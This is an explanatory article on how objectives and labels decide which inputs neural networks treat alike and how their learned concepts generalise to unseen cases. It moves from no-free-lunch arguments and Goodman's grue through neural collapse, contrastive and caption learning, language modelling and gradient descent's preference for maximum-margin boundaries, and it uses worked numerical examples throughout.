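# How training signals determine the generalisation of concepts learned by neural networks

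## Concepts, training signals and unseen cases

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers give the program examples rather than writing down the rule it should follow, and an automatic procedure changes the weights until the program's outputs fit the examples. The main question is how the trained network handles inputs for which nobody supplied an answer. A network trained on photographs of cups and other crockery will classify any photograph, whether it shows a mug in bad light, a Japanese tea bowl or a silver trophy. Researchers call this step from examples to new cases generalisation.

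People also generalise from cases they have seen to cases they haven't. A child sees a few dozen cups and then applies the word to thousands of others. In 1748 David Hume asked what justifies expecting a pattern in past cases to continue in new ones, and philosophers have argued about it since. The question becomes concrete with neural networks, because researchers can measure every part of the network and analyse much of it mathematically.

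### One step of training

Suppose four yes/no facts describe each object: whether it has a handle, whether it is ceramic, whether it is taller than it is wide, and whether it comes with a saucer. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. About the smallest network that can do anything with this has one weight per fact. It multiplies each 1 or 0 by its weight, adds the results into a score *s*, and squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1:

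*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

This number serves as the probability that the object is a cup. With all four weights at zero, *p* is 0.5 for everything.

Training reduces the value of an objective, or loss function, which defines what counts as an error. A common choice for yes/no labels is −log *p* when the object is a cup and −log(1 − *p*) when it is not, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to "cup". The loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. A gradient step calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

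The network now receives a squat ceramic mug with a handle and no saucer, labelled "cup". With a step size of 1, the weights for "handle" and "ceramic" rise from 0 to 0.5, and the other two don't change. The mug's probability rises to 0.73. The probability for a tall wooden tankard with a handle also rises, to 0.62, though nobody labelled the tankard. A tall glass vase, which shares neither feature with the mug, stays at 0.5.

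In this small example of generalisation, training on one object's label changed the network's answer for another because the two objects share a weight. The features and network design, both chosen before training, determine which objects share weights.

Larger networks stack many such units in layers. An input's representation is the list of numbers that an inner layer computes for it, and the network tends to treat inputs with similar representations similarly. The training signal is what changes the weights. It consists of the objective and the labels used in it, or the text, pairs of images, human ratings or rewards that replace those labels.

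Here, "concept" means a network's tendency to treat a set of inputs alike, together with the representation that produces the tendency. This definition is deliberately minimal and leaves open whether the network grasps a meaning. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, similarly ties concepts to abilities rather than to mental states, and uses the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between a concept's meaning and its extension. The extension of "cup" is all cups, including those nobody has seen yet. People who label photographs draw on what they know about cups, such as that one drinks from them, whereas the network gets only part of the extension.

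The responses of a unit inside a network can fit several concepts. Räz discusses a network that learned to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars, and in which some inner units seemed to respond to aeroplanes. He suggests that the network may instead have picked up "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where a person sees a plane. Both descriptions match the photographs, and they would differ only for an object that none of the photographs shows.

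New cases may come from the same distribution as the training data or from a different one. A photograph of a cup from the same shop catalogue as the training photographs is in distribution, even if that cup was not in the training set. A charcoal sketch of a cup differs systematically from the catalogue photographs, so it is out of distribution. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that the main mathematical theories of generalisation cover the in-distribution case, and that no guarantee holds in general out of distribution. Networks can still make errors on unseen in-distribution cases.

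### Counting the possible extensions

The four facts about crockery allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of object. Any division of these kinds into cups and non-cups is a candidate extension for "cup". Each kind can be in or out, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 candidates. Most look absurd (everything ceramic with a saucer, plus everything wooden, squat and handleless), but a label can't rule out a candidate for being absurd.

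Labelling ten of the sixteen objects rules out every division that contradicts a label. The other six objects can each be inside or outside the extension, so 2⁶ = 64 divisions remain, and all of them fit the training data perfectly. Each unlabelled object is inside the extension in 32 of these divisions and outside it in the other 32, so a majority vote across them would tie on every new case. Even with fifteen objects labelled, two divisions remain, one with the sixteenth object inside the extension and one with it outside.

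Whatever a learner guesses for the six objects, it gets an average of three right across the 64 divisions. It gets all six right under one division, all six wrong under another, and exactly three right under 20 of them. A learner that reversed every sensible guess would have the same tally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) work through the same exercise in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* with bowls of oatmeal. Three features give eight kinds of bowl, and tasting six of them leaves four possibilities for the other two.

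The same holds at a larger scale. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) worked with seven yes/no features, which give 128 inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible rules. After 64 inputs were labelled, about 2 × 10¹⁹ rules still fit. When they picked among those rules at random, the predictions for the other 64 inputs were no better than chance.

So a learner that beats chance must favour some of the rules that fit the labels over others, for reasons the labels do not supply. Whatever makes it do this is called its inductive bias. The small crockery network has a strong one. Even with an adjustable threshold, such a network can draw only 1,882 of the 65,536 divisions. It cannot draw most of the absurd ones, but it also cannot draw some reasonable ones, such as "ceramic or with a saucer, but not both". Large networks can express nearly every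 rule, and their bias lies in which of the rules that fit the labels training tends to reach.

### No free lunch

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave the tie its general form. Let *d* be the training data, *A* and *B* any two learning algorithms, and Φ the expected error on inputs outside the training data. If every possible labelling of the world is equally likely, then

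E(Φ | *d*, *A*) = E(Φ | *d*, *B*)

and for yes/no labels both sides equal one half. This is the best-known of the "no free lunch" theorems. It holds for the plain way of scoring in which each wrong answer costs the same. For some other scores, such as squared error, Wolpert (1995) found that certain algorithms do have an advantage before any assumption about the world.

The theorem also applies to methods for choosing between learning algorithms. Cross-validation, the standard method, tests each algorithm on held-back data and selects the one that predicts it best. Anti-cross-validation selects the one that predicts it worst. Averaged over all labellings, the two methods do equally well. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, remarks that no scientist would choose anti-cross-validation, but that nobody has yet formally stated the assumption about the world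 that would justify rejecting it.

The result depends on treating all labellings as equally likely, which means assuming that even after ten million labelled objects, the next label is still a coin toss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this assumption already contains the conclusion. They agree that all learners are equal in a universe where nothing can be learned, but see no reason to think the actual universe is like that. Wolpert does not claim that it is. He describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proofs, and warns that showing real problems are *not* uniformly distributed does not yet favour any particular algorithm. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is used on, and someone has to establish that alignment.

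These positions are closer than the polemics suggest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept a weaker statement, which requires no assumption about probabilities, that every learner working from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. This weaker statement is enough to show that inductive bias is unavoidable.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence about the alignment by measuring how far real labels can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints it. Random labellings almost never have short programs. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by even 20 bits is at most about one in 500,000. By contrast, when Goldblum and colleagues used trained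 networks to compress the labels of image collections and ordinary tables, the labels shrank far below the size that random ones would need.

Networks are also biased towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated short binary sequences from untrained language models with random weights, and repetitive sequences appeared exponentially more often than complicated ones. They also trained image networks on tables of data reshaped into pseudo-images. These networks performed well even though the pseudo-images had none of the spatial structure that such networks are designed to use.

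Some other property of networks might explain this correlation, so Mingard and colleagues varied the bias itself. They took a network ten layers deep and forty units wide and changed only the spread of its random starting weights. A narrow spread produced a strong bias towards simple rules, which a wide spread weakened. They trained both versions until each fitted the same 64 labels without error. The weakly biased version did much worse on the remaining inputs when the target rule was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

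The reason is again that complex rules far outnumber simple ones. The number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the probability of each rule has to fall about as fast just to keep the complex rules from collectively outweighing the simple ones. In the weakly biased network, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average rule, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex rules.

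This answers the theorem for real data, but it leaves the cup example unresolved, because a simple rule that fits the data may not be the intended one. The strongly biased networks usually learned rules simpler than the target. "Comes with a saucer" is simpler than anything a person means by "cup", and it might fit nearly every label in photographs from a café. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues for distrusting easy solutions to hard problems because they probably rely on shortcut features, which predict the label in training but aren't part of the concept.

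### Grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the same difficulty with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if someone observes it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. If people have examined a thousand emeralds so far and found them all green, then all thousand are also grue. The evidence is the same for both descriptions, but an emerald first dug up after the date will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

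A similar concept can be defined for the crockery. Call an object a "grup" if it is one of the ten labelled objects and is a cup, or if it is one of the six others and is not a cup. "Grup" fits all ten labels but gives the opposite answer to "cup" for each of the other six objects. It is one of the 64 divisions consistent with the labels, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from "cup".

The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject the word, because "green" would also need a date if it were defined for people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (the same definition with the colours swapped) as their basic colour words. For them, "green" would mean grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise. Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011) concludes that which generalisation people take their experience to support depends partly on how they already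 think and talk. Goodman (1984) wrote that a sound induction needs the right categories as well as the right logical form, and that a category, unlike a sentence, is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) uses his term "projectible" for predicates that can support sound inductions.

Grue is also a problem for the appeal to simplicity, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with "grue" among its basic commands, the program for grue is short and the one for green is long. Switching between general-purpose languages provably changes the length by no more than a fixed amount, which hardly matters when there are millions of labels but can determine which rule counts as simplest when there are only ten. In a network, the architecture and the input format play the role of the language. The claim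 that networks favour simple rules is therefore true in the sense of simple *for that network*, and whether those rules are also simple for us has to be checked case by case.

Goodman's own solution appealed to the history of a word's use rather than to simplicity. He held that "green" is projectible because people have long used it in predictions, while "grue" has no such record; he called this entrenchment. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, observes that the proposal has had surprisingly little attention, and discusses it alongside a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, in which everything a person has ever done with "plus" fits a deviant operation, "quus", equally well. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that Goodman's solution fails too.

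The Japanese tea bowl discussed earlier, which has no handle and no saucer, raises a question of prediction and a question of correctness. How a given network will treat the bowl depends on the training signal and the learner's bias. On the view associated with the later Wittgenstein, whether it *ought* to count as a cup depends on how a community uses the word. A network trained on labels or text gets only a finite sample of that use. It remains an open question whether the objective and the bias extend that use to new cases as the community would and, if they don't, what makes the community's way the right one.

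## How training objectives decide which inputs are treated alike

The crockery network's four features were fixed, and training changed only their weights. Larger networks also learn their features, so the objective shapes the representation too, and therefore which inputs the network treats alike. Three objectives cover much of current practice: picking the right label, matching a picture with an altered copy or a caption, and predicting the next word. They share one calculation but differ in what counts as the right answer.

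### Classification by cross-entropy

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cups, bowls and vases. Its last inner layer turns each photograph into a representation *x*, and each class *k* has a list of weights *w*ₖ of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the class a score *z*ₖ. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

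For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.67 for "cup", 0.24 for "bowl" and 0.09 for "vase". The cross-entropy loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the right class, so the loss is 0.41 if the photograph shows a cup.

The gradient for each score is the probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. With a step size of 1, the cup score would rise by 0.33, the bowl score would fall by 0.24 and the vase score by 0.09. The corresponding push on the representation is 0.33 times the cup weights, minus 0.24 times the bowl weights, minus 0.09 times the vase weights.

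These numbers depend only on the scores and the label, so they don't indicate which property made the photograph a photograph of a cup. If it shows a handle, a saucer and a kitchen table, the step strengthens the link from "cup" to all three, in proportion to how strongly the representation encodes each. If a white cup and a blue cup have the same scores, the loss pushes their representations in exactly the same direction and by the same amount, and it has no term for keeping them apart.

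Training keeps updating the network even after its answers are right. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, so a network that gives the correct class a probability of 99% on every training image still gets a small update in the same direction at every step.

### The collapse of differences within a class

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied the eventual effect of this pushing. They trained 480 networks, using three designs and seven image collections, and kept training long after the networks classified nearly all the training images correctly. The representations of the training images in each class converged towards the class average. The averages became equally distant from the overall centre and from one another, at angles whose cosine is −1/(*C* − 1) for *C* classes. This angle is 120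 degrees for three classes and just over 90 for a thousand. The classifier's weights lined up with the averages, so that the network assigned each image to the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues called this neural collapse.

At the limit, every training cup has the same representation, so none is more typical or borderline than another, and the average for "cup" is exactly as far from the average for "mug" as from the average for "fire engine". A Japanese tea bowl is classified as a cup if its representation is closer to the cup average than to any other class average.

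Cross-entropy pushes networks towards collapse, but many networks in ordinary use stop well short of it. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the original measurements, the variation within classes was about a ten-thousandth of the variation between classes for handwritten digits, the easiest collection, but exceeded it for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the same quantity on two photograph collections and two text collections, and found no strong evidence of collapse within a standard number of training steps.

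Representations that appear to have collapsed completely can still preserve distinctions absent from the training labels. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. A network trained on the merged labels formed five tight clusters, as expected, but each contained two smaller clusters, one for each original class. These remained separate even after 1,000 passes through the data. A clustering method that never saw the original labels could recover them from the representations, and a simple classifier built on the recovered labels scored over 93% on test images, about what the same network design achieves when trained with all ten labels.

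Grouping by visual likeness appeared early in training, and grouping by label developed on top of it later. When Yang and colleagues instead split each class at random into two, the representations first formed the ten natural clusters and only later the twenty that matched the labels. A network's concept at any moment therefore depends on both how the inputs look and how they are labelled, and the labels have more influence as training goes on.

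Researchers disagree about whether collapse carries over to new images, which matters for the extension of a concept. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse does not appear on test images, and that in some settings more collapse on the training set went with worse test results. The training images of cups can therefore share a point while an unseen cup lands some way off. Yang and colleagues, however, cite a 2021 study that found collapse on test images and even on new classes.

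### Better accuracy and worse transfer

If training erases differences within a class, the network should do worse on other tasks that depend on those differences. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested nine losses by training eight networks with each on ImageNet. They froze the networks and fitted linear classifiers to their representations of images from eight other datasets, including car models, flowers and bird species. They also measured class separation, defined as one minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between all images. A value of 1 would mean that each class had collapsed to a single point.

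| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Car models (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 60.3 | 76.9 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.43 | 56.1 | 75.7 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 36.7 | 71.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 15.3 | 56.3 |

Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes/no question, and cosine softmax scores a class by the angle between representation and weights. Both beat plain cross-entropy on ImageNet by 0.9 points, but their features were worse for telling cars apart. Across all nine losses, higher separation went with lower transfer (rank correlation −0.93).

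Because the nine losses differ in many ways, Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting, the temperature in cosine softmax, which is a number that divides the scores. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.08 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% and class separation from 0.24 to 0.77, but accuracy on cars fell from 62.9% to 25.7%. They describe such representations as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. The exception was a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where a little more separation did no harm. This fits their account, because 25 of the 37 breeds are ImageNet classes.

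However, when Kornblith and colleagues trained the whole network further on the new task, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% whichever loss they had started with. The losses had produced similar representations through most of the network and different ones only in roughly the last third, which is also the part that changes most in further training. So the choice among these losses mostly affects what information a network discards in its final layers.

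Discarding differences between inputs of the same class can also help a network detect unfamiliar inputs. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compares two parts of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. One part is more collapsed, meaning that it groups images of the same class into tighter clusters. On new tasks from eight other datasets, classifiers built on the more collapsed part misclassified 66% of images, compared with 42% for the less collapsed part. But when the detection threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the more collapsed part wrongly accepted 65% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 88% for the less collapsed part. Tight clusters leave empty space around them, so an unfamiliar input is more likely to fall there.

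Harun and colleagues take this as a reason to give each job its own layers. Their evidence for the trade-off is good, but it is hard to say how much of the transfer gain comes from preventing collapse. The ordinary network had a transfer error of 50%. Their version had an error of 52% with the usual normalisation method (the rule for rescaling values inside the network) and 42% after they replaced that method.

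### Coarse and fine labels

The labels determine which differences between inputs the loss ignores. A label set with only "crockery" and "furniture" doesn't require a network to distinguish cups from bowls, while one that includes "espresso cup" and "teacup" requires it to distinguish even kinds of cup. Finer labels might therefore give richer representations.

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, explain how finer labels can lead a network to learn more features. Most photographs of cats and dogs differ in the shape of the ears, so a network trained with the labels "cat" and "dog" can do well on ears alone, but it then fails on a close-up of fur. With the labels "Persian cat" and "poodle", fur texture is common within each class, so the network also learns it through gradient updates. Hong and colleagues prove a version of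 this for a two-layer network, assuming error-free labels and features that don't overlap. Training with either kind of label leads to a small error on easy images, but only fine labels lead to a small error on images that lack the common feature.

Their experiment is consistent with this. They pretrained networks on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, using labels from different levels of its hierarchy, and then fine-tuned them on the usual 1,000 classes. Accuracy rose with the number of pretraining classes. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that reducing the pretraining labels to about 1,000 classes removed most of the benefit of pretraining, even though the network had been trained on far more images than one trained only on the smaller dataset.

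More recent work has narrowed the claim. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on either two broad classes or their eight subclasses, then tested both on the broad distinction. On handwritten Japanese characters, fine labels helped when there were few examples. With more examples, the networks trained on the broad classes did better, because networks of this size struggled to fit the finer distinctions. Fine labels compared more favourably in larger networks.

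How the subclasses were grouped also mattered. A network can separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks by looking for wheels and paws, so it doesn't need to learn the boundary between cats and dogs. But to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, it needs nearly every boundary that fine labels would teach. Pirovano and colleagues use the term "boundary redundancy" for the share of these boundaries that a task doesn't need. Fine labels never helped on the grouping where they expected redundancy to be highest, and consistently helped on the one where they expected it to be lowest. They acknowledge that they have no general measure of redundancy, and leave the largest modern network designs for later work.

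This may also explain why Yang and colleagues' merged labels erased so little. Hong and colleagues assume that the members of a broad class share an easy feature, but aeroplanes and dogs have no obvious feature in common, so a network that gives both the same label must still recognise each of them. Merging cups with mugs would probably have erased more, since the network could recognise both by their handles.

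It would be wrong, though, to think of coarse labels as giving a blurred copy of the fine-label representation. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks from scratch on between 2 and 64 classes, keeping the images and the design fixed. They made the classes by splitting ImageNet at the median along the main directions of variation in an existing network's representations. In that existing network, four such classes overlapped. In a network trained on the four labels they occupied separate regions. Mehta and Bonner then reduced the coarse and fine representations to their leading directions and compared each with brain recordings. If one were a simplified form of the other, the scores should have converged, and they didn't. (The coarsely trained networks also matched human similarity judgements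 unusually well.)

Eight classes provide at most three bits of information per image, compared with about ten for a thousand classes. This slightly understates the information used, because the splits came from networks that had already learned from fine labels or captions. But Mehta and Bonner got similar results with hand-made categories, while classes based on raw pixel statistics such as brightness and contrast did badly. Which inputs share a label evidently matters at least as much as how many labels there are.

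### Altered copies as a definition of sameness

Contrastive learning needs no labels. A program takes a photograph, makes an altered copy by cropping, flipping or recolouring it, and trains the network to match the copy with the original among a batch of other photographs. The usual loss, called InfoNCE, is

*L* = −log [ e^(*s*(*i*, *i*⁺)/τ) / Σₖ e^(*s*(*i*, *k*)/τ) ]

Here *i* is the original, *i*⁺ its altered copy, *s* the similarity of two representations, and τ a temperature. The sum runs over the copy and all the other photographs in the batch. This is cross-entropy again, with photographs in place of classes. If the copy scores 2 and two other photographs score 1 and 0, the probabilities are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The gradient pulls the copy's representation towards the original's and pushes the others away, most strongly the one already most similar to the original.

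Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, show that the resemblance is exact and extends to more than 23 training methods. For each input *i*, let *p*(*j*|*i*) say which items *j* ought to count as its neighbours, and let *q*(*j*|*i*) say which ones the network's representations make its neighbours. The methods all minimise the average over inputs of

Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) log [ *p*(*j*|*i*) / *q*(*j*|*i*) ]

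which is zero when the two agree. In classification the neighbour of a photograph is its class, and in contrastive learning it is another copy of the same photograph. Whoever designs the training chooses *p*, and thereby decides what sameness is going to be.

Suppose a representation records only shape and colour, so that two pictures have similarity *a* if their shapes match, plus *b* if their colours match. The original is a red cup, its altered copy is a blue cup, and the only other picture in the batch is a red bowl. The copy's similarity to the original is *a* and the bowl's is *b*, so with τ = 1 the loss is log(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Starting from *a* = *b* = 1, a gradient step of size 1 raises *a* to 1.5 and lowers *b* to 0.5. Further steps keep reducing the contribution of matching colours to similarity.

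If the alteration instead keeps the colour but distorts the shape beyond recognition, and the other picture is a blue cup, then the copy scores *b* and the blue cup scores *a*. The same step now raises *b* and lowers *a*. This network learns to group red things, whereas the other, trained from the same red cup, learns to group cups of all colours.

How much colour a network loses depends on how thorough the recolouring is. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextures*, offer a theory that makes this precise. They pair each input *x* with a context *A*, which may be a label, an altered copy or some text. For any function *g* of the context, they define

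(*Tg*)(*x*) = E[*g*(*A*) | *x*]

The operator *T* takes a function *g* of the context and gives, for each input *x*, the average value of *g* over the contexts that go with *x*. The best representation with *d* numbers provably consists, in effect, of the *d* functions of the input that preserve the most information about the context (technically, the top singular functions of *T*).

Two inputs with the same distribution of contexts therefore get the same representation at the optimum. If random recolouring turns a red cup and a blue cup into the same range of copies, the best representation is identical for both. If the recolouring is mild, the two ranges differ and the representation keeps some information about colour. The same reasoning gives a short explanation of neural collapse. When every photograph of a cup has the label "cup" with certainty, all cups have the same context, so they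 get the same representation at the optimum. Zhai and colleagues prove their result for labels with squared error, the loss that separated classes most strongly in Kornblith and colleagues' measurements. They don't analyse how close training brings a real network to the optimum, and the split clusters of aeroplanes and dogs suggest that the remaining distance can matter.

A useful context must also be neither too close to the input nor too far from it. The network doesn't learn to ignore anything if the copy is identical to the original, or to keep anything if the two are unrelated. Zhai and colleagues propose a way to measure whether a context falls between these extremes without knowing the later task, and their measure correlated with actual performance on many datasets. They also argue that once a model is large enough to approximate the optimal functions, making it larger helps little,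 and further progress has to come from better contexts.

InfoNCE does not pair different cups, so if a second cup is in the batch, the loss pushes it away like any other photograph. Cups can still end up near one another, because crops of different cups often look alike and the network has to place similar-looking crops close together. Alshammari and colleagues reduce the unwanted pushing by adding some uncertainty to *p*, so that other pictures in the batch count as possible neighbours. They report that a method using this change to sort ImageNet without labels beat the previous best by 8%.

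Clusters that form in this indirect way keep more internal variety than those of a classifier. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore examines collapse only along the directions that a later decision uses. A handful of labels is enough to separate cups from bowls if cups vary little along the line from the average cup to the average bowl. Cups can differ by any amount in other respects, and another task can use those differences.

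### Captions as a definition of sameness

A sentence can also serve as the altered copy. OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP learned from photographs paired with captions. One network represents the photograph and another the caption, and an InfoNCE loss pulls each photograph towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch.

When a network learns to match images with captions, the caption writers' words determine which images it treats alike. Photographs of a red cup and a blue cup, both captioned "a cup of tea", move towards the same point in the network's representation space. If enough people write "my blue cup", colour helps to identify the right caption, so the network retains it. The shared word "cup" also pulls images of trophies and teacups somewhat towards each other, although they look nothing alike. The loss does little to preserve differences that people see but rarely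 write down, such as which side the handle is on.

Captions are a much looser signal than a fixed label set. One photograph could have many captions, so its context is a range of possible sentences, which can partly overlap with another photograph's. In the terms of Zhai and colleagues, this allows for degrees of similarity, which a label assigned with certainty rules out. One person might caption a photograph of the Japanese tea bowl "a cup of green tea" and another "a ceramic bowl", and the photograph's representation would then lie somewhere between the two.

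### Next-token prediction

Language models learn from text alone. They divide it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the objective is to predict each token from those before it:

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

The probabilities come from a softmax over the whole vocabulary, so the task is classification with tens of thousands of classes. The text itself supplies the labels, so no one has to annotate it.

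In the 1950s, linguists including Zellig Harris proposed the distributional hypothesis, which holds that expressions are similar in meaning to the extent that they occur in similar contexts. Molino and Tagliabue (2023), in *Witgenstein's influence on artificial intelligence*, trace a parallel line from Wittgenstein through Margaret Masterman, who attended his lectures in 1933–34 and later founded a research unit in Cambridge that worked on machine translation. Word2vec, from 2013, popularised the idea for neural networks. In one version, the network had to predict a missing word from its context, such as "brown" in "The quick … fox jumps". The weights it learned for each word then served as that word's representation.

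Suppose a network learns to predict the last word of the sentences "She drank tea from the mug", "She drank tea from the cup" and "She drove home in the car". It represents the opening about tea as (1, 0) and the one about driving as (0, 1). The representations of "mug", "cup" and "car" all start at (0, 0), so each word initially has a probability of one third after either opening.

In the first sentence the right answer is "mug". Its representation moves two thirds of the way along (1, 0), and those of "cup" and "car" move one third of the way in the opposite direction. The second sentence does the same for "cup". The third moves "car" along (0, 1) and the other two against it. Adding up the moves from all three sentences gives:

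- mug: (⅓, −⅓)
- cup: (⅓, −⅓)
- car: (−⅔, ⅔)

"Mug" and "cup" now have identical representations, although they never occurred in the same sentence and each appearance of one pushed the other away. They match because the same contexts pulled and pushed both. After "She drank tea from the", each has a probability of 0.42 and "car" has 0.16.

More text would separate "cup" and "mug" again. "They won the cup" is much more common than "They won the mug", so the representation of "cup" would gain a component that "mug" lacks. Word2vec uses one list of numbers for both senses of "cup", the teacup and the trophy. Later language models recompute a word's representation from its surroundings, so they can distinguish the two senses. The objective can also give similar representations to words that a speaker would carefully distinguish. "Hot" and "cold" fit most of the same sentences, so a network that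 learned only from a few neighbouring words would place them close together.

The gradient also changes the representations of contexts. It moves the representation of "She drank tea from the" towards "mug". The words that follow "He sipped his coffee out of a" lead to similar changes in its representation, so the two openings come to resemble each other. The network learns to treat stretches of text alike when similar text is likely to follow them.

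That makes for a very fine-grained signal. A photograph in ImageNet has one label, but a paragraph has a target at every word, and nearly any property of a cup can affect some later word. Its colour matters if somebody asks for "the blue one", and its material matters if somebody drops it. A network can ignore a difference at no cost only if the difference never changes what people go on to write. BERT, a model from 2018, has a related objective: the program hides a few words of a sentence, and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. Molino and Tagliabue regard the success of such methods as support for the view that meaning depends on use. They add that Wittgenstein's examples mix words with actions such as fetching building stones, which a network trained only on text never sees. (Whether prediction amounts to meaning is a further dispute.)

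### What different objectives have in common

In 2024, researchers proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations grow more alike, even across different training objectives and between images and text. If so, the objective alone does not determine which inputs a network treats alike.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a more limited version of this idea. They suppose that each object has a few attributes, which are the same for every model, and that a model's representation of the object is roughly a weighted sum of those attributes plus noise. The weights depend on the objective and the training data. As evidence, they broke representations down into small sets of active attributes, which typically matched better across models than the original representations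 did. If they are right, two models can place the same items close together but differ in overall layout, and models with similar objectives should have more similar representations. Earlier measurements fit both expectations.

They also found that the agreement depends on how much data there is for each item. Across language models and text-embedding models (which turn whole passages into lists of numbers), common words had more consistent neighbours than rare ones. The disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, just as sampling error in a survey shrinks with the square root of the sample size. By that rule, a word four times as common has about half the noise, so two models should agree more about which words are similar to "cup" than about which are similar to "saucer".

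## Which features are learned when several fit the labels

Training with cross-entropy links a label to every property of its examples, but more strongly to some than to others. These differences don't affect the network's answer as long as the properties occur together, but they start to matter when a new case has one property and lacks another.

### Two examples and two features

Suppose we describe each piece of crockery by its handle size and depth, both in centimetres above or below the average. The training set contains one cup, at (3, 1), and one object that isn't a cup, at (−3, −1). A linear classifier with weight *a* for handle size and *b* for depth fits both labels whenever 3*a* + *b* is positive, so it can use either measurement alone, with weights (1, 0) or (0, 1). The first weights classify a shallow dish with a large handle, at (3, −1), as a cup, but the second don't.

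Gradient descent starts from zero weights and uses the same yes/no loss as before (the logistic loss). Each object initially has a probability of 0.5, so its error is 0.5. The cup moves the weights by half of (3, 1). The other object moves them by the same amount, because moving away from (−3, −1) means moving towards (3, 1). With a step size of 1, the weights become (3, 1). Every later step has the same direction, so the dish's score is always a positive multiple of 9 − 1 = 8. The network therefore classifies the dish as a cup, in line with the handle.

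If we measure depth in quarter-centimetres instead, the training objects become (3, 4) and (−3, −4), and the dish becomes (3, −4). The crockery and labels have not changed, but the weights now grow along (3, 4), so the dish's score is proportional to 9 − 16 = −7 and the network rejects it. A feature's size affects the score twice here, first through how fast its weight grows and again when the weight multiplies the input.

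Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved what happens with any number of examples. Write *x*ₙ for an example and *y*ₙ for its label, 1 or −1. After *t* steps the weights are

*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* log *t* + *ρ*(*t*)

where *ŵ* is the shortest list of weights for which *y*ₙ(*ŵ* · *x*ₙ) ≥ 1 on every example, and *ρ*(*t*) grows far more slowly than log *t*, if at all. The direction of the weights therefore approaches that of *ŵ*, which gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. For the crockery in centimetres, *ŵ* is (0.3, 0.1), and its boundary lies 3.16 from each object. A boundary that used only the handle would lie 3 away, and one that used only the depth would lie 1 away.

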